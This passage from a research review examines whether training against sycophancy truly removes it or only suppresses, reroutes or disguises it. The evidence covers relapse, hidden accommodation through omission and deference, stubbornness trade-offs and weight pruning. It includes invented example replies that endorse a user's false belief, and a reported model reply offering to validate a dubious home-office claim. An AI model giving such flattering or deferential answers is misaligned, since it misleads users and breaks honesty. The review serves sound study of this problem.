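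Research on other safety training gives some reason to expect sycophancy to return after further training. Wang and colleagues, in their study of sycophancy and refusal, cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusal of harmful requests. This is only an analogy, because refusal and sycophancy are different behaviors. They call their own method's reduction in sycophancy persistent only in the sense that it lasted after they removed the injected feature, and they don't claim that it would survive additional training.

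To test directly for relapse, researchers could take a model that has learned to resist false claims, train it on unrelated data, and measure its sycophancy after every few hundred examples. They would do the same with a comparison model that had never been very sycophantic. If the first model began to yield after 200 examples and the comparison model only after 2,000, some of the old tendency had probably survived. No one appears to have published such a test for sycophancy. A suitable comparison model could be difficult to find, because even base models often follow false suggestions.

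### Rerouting through other components

Researchers have little evidence that training against sycophancy moves it from one set of components to another. To show this, they would have to find the components that carry a user's influence before training, show that these matter less afterwards, and identify others that have taken over. The last step is essential because large models such as Llama-3.1-70B may already have spare components that can carry this influence before this training.

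The closest comparison is evidence against rerouting in ordinary post-training. Gupta and colleagues reset one attention layer at a time to its output on a prompt without a cue. The most effective layer accounted for about half of the changed answers on average, in both base models (51%) and assistants (54%). In three of the five model pairs, the base model and the assistant had the same most effective layer. But the comparison covers only five pairs, and the assistants' developers may not have been training them to resist cues.

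Pandey's DPO experiment changed the internal computation somewhat. Removing the direction for false statements reduced Mistral's sycophancy by 14% before training and 22% afterward. Removing the direction for users' false claims slightly increased Mistral's separation of true from false statements before training, but reduced it by 18% afterward. Pandey interprets these changes as a closer link between the two tasks. They could also mean that the model had started to use the error signal differently, but they don't identify new components that produce agreement.

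Routes to sycophancy that a model already has, such as the partly separate heads for stated answers and bare challenges, may be a more practical concern than new ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes, as hypotheses to test, three routes defined by combinations of human personality traits. Group pressure and warmth would trigger quiet compliance, appeals to status would trigger enthusiastic flattery, and the risk of conflict would trigger cautious deference. If these hypotheses are right, training could close one route and leave the others open. A test that used a different kind of pressure would then look like evidence of rerouting, even though the model was using a route it had before training.

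### Agreement in another form

A model can stop saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia and still accommodate a user who believes it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several ways this can happen, illustrated here with invented replies.

| Form | Reply to a user who is sure that Sydney is the capital |
|---|---|
| Omission | Plans the user's trip to "the capital" and never mentions Canberra |
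| Implicit agreement | "Sydney has everything people look for in a capital." |
| Certainty matching | "I may well be mistaken, but I had thought it was Canberra." |
| Deference | "You clearly know more about Australia than I do." |

A test that counts only explicit endorsements would miss all of these, and training that penalizes only endorsements could make them more common.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured how often a reply counts as a refusal but still accommodates the user. The study collected 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models to prompts that invited flattery, agreement with errors or approval of bad conduct. A language model scored each reply on five-point scales for refusal and sycophancy. Of all the replies, 18.8% were judged refusals yet scored 3 or higher for sycophancy. In one of these, a user wanted support for claiming 90% of a house as a home office. The model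 declined to endorse the claim but offered to "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest".

These figures show that refusal and accommodation can coexist, but not that training turned one into the other. Keough didn't compare the same model before and after training against sycophancy. Many of the prompts asked for nothing harmful, so judging responses by refusal could measure little. The judge was one of the Gemini models being tested, and the five people who checked its scores were Keough and four acquaintances, three of them relatives.

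Keough's comparison of model generations shows that progress can reverse. Without special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 in the Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 in the 2.5 models. Across all conditions, the 3.0 models returned to about the level of the 2.0 models. The rise can't be attributed to the loss of an earlier remedy, because these are separate releases whose training may differ in many ways.

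Reducing false agreement doesn't necessarily increase flattery. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered models away from or toward false agreement, praise hardly changed. Steering differs from training, but the result is some evidence against the idea that a fixed tendency to please must show up in another form when false agreement is suppressed. The research still lacks a study that trains a model to correct false claims and then scores its omissions, hedges and praise as carefully as its endorsements.

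### Stubbornness as a side effect

Training can also replace sycophancy with the opposite error, stubbornness. Stubbornness isn't a hidden form of agreement, but it can lower a sycophancy rate just as effectively. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested whether models resisted unsupported pressure from users and whether they updated when users supplied real evidence. Methods applied during training and methods applied to finished models both often improved one behavior at the expense of the other, sometimes even when the researchers optimized for both.

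The paper traces the trade-off to neurons and attention heads involved in both yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. The directions for the two behaviors also partly overlapped, so steering a model away from one could steer it away from the other. Removing the shared part before steering modestly improved results on questions about common misconceptions, but only in some models.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy comes from a generally useful process, revising answers in response to new information, which goes wrong when models give a user's bare assertion too much weight. They tested four commercial models and found that the same false claim changed more answers when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that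 changed their answer usually followed the source.

They also tested whether models agree in order to please the user. Some prompts said that the user would see the model's answer, and others said that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. This result doesn't rule out an override that training has made automatic, but it would be hard to explain if models agreed only when they expected the user's approval.

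On this account, a low sycophancy rate may simply mean that a model responds less to everything. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. (These aren't sycophancy rates, because half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong.) Opus 5 also adopted fewer suggestions from a credible source, 27% compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The two models differ in many ways, so the researchers also used system prompts and steering to reduce sycophancy in individual models. The models then adopted fewer suggestions from both the user and the source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in commercial models and 0.90 in open ones).

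Shapira and colleagues came closest to removing the tendency with their most drastic intervention, which set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell substantially, even under conditions they had not used to choose the weights, and scores on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact. But the edited models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, a behavior the researchers had not used to choose the weights. The intervention edited the weights directly instead of retraining the models, and the held-out tests don't rule out that other kinds of pressure or later training could bring the tendency back.

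No study has yet shown that training removes sycophancy from any model. The evidence that training only suppresses it is indirect, and comes mainly from two findings. Training gains in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma transferred weakly to new kinds of pressure, and sycophancy rose in OLMo 3 after training that looked neutral. No before-and-after comparison has tested whether training reroutes the tendency or displaces it into flattery or omission. The most direct evidence is that models become less likely to change their answers when they should, which researchers have observed after training, prompting, steering and pruning.
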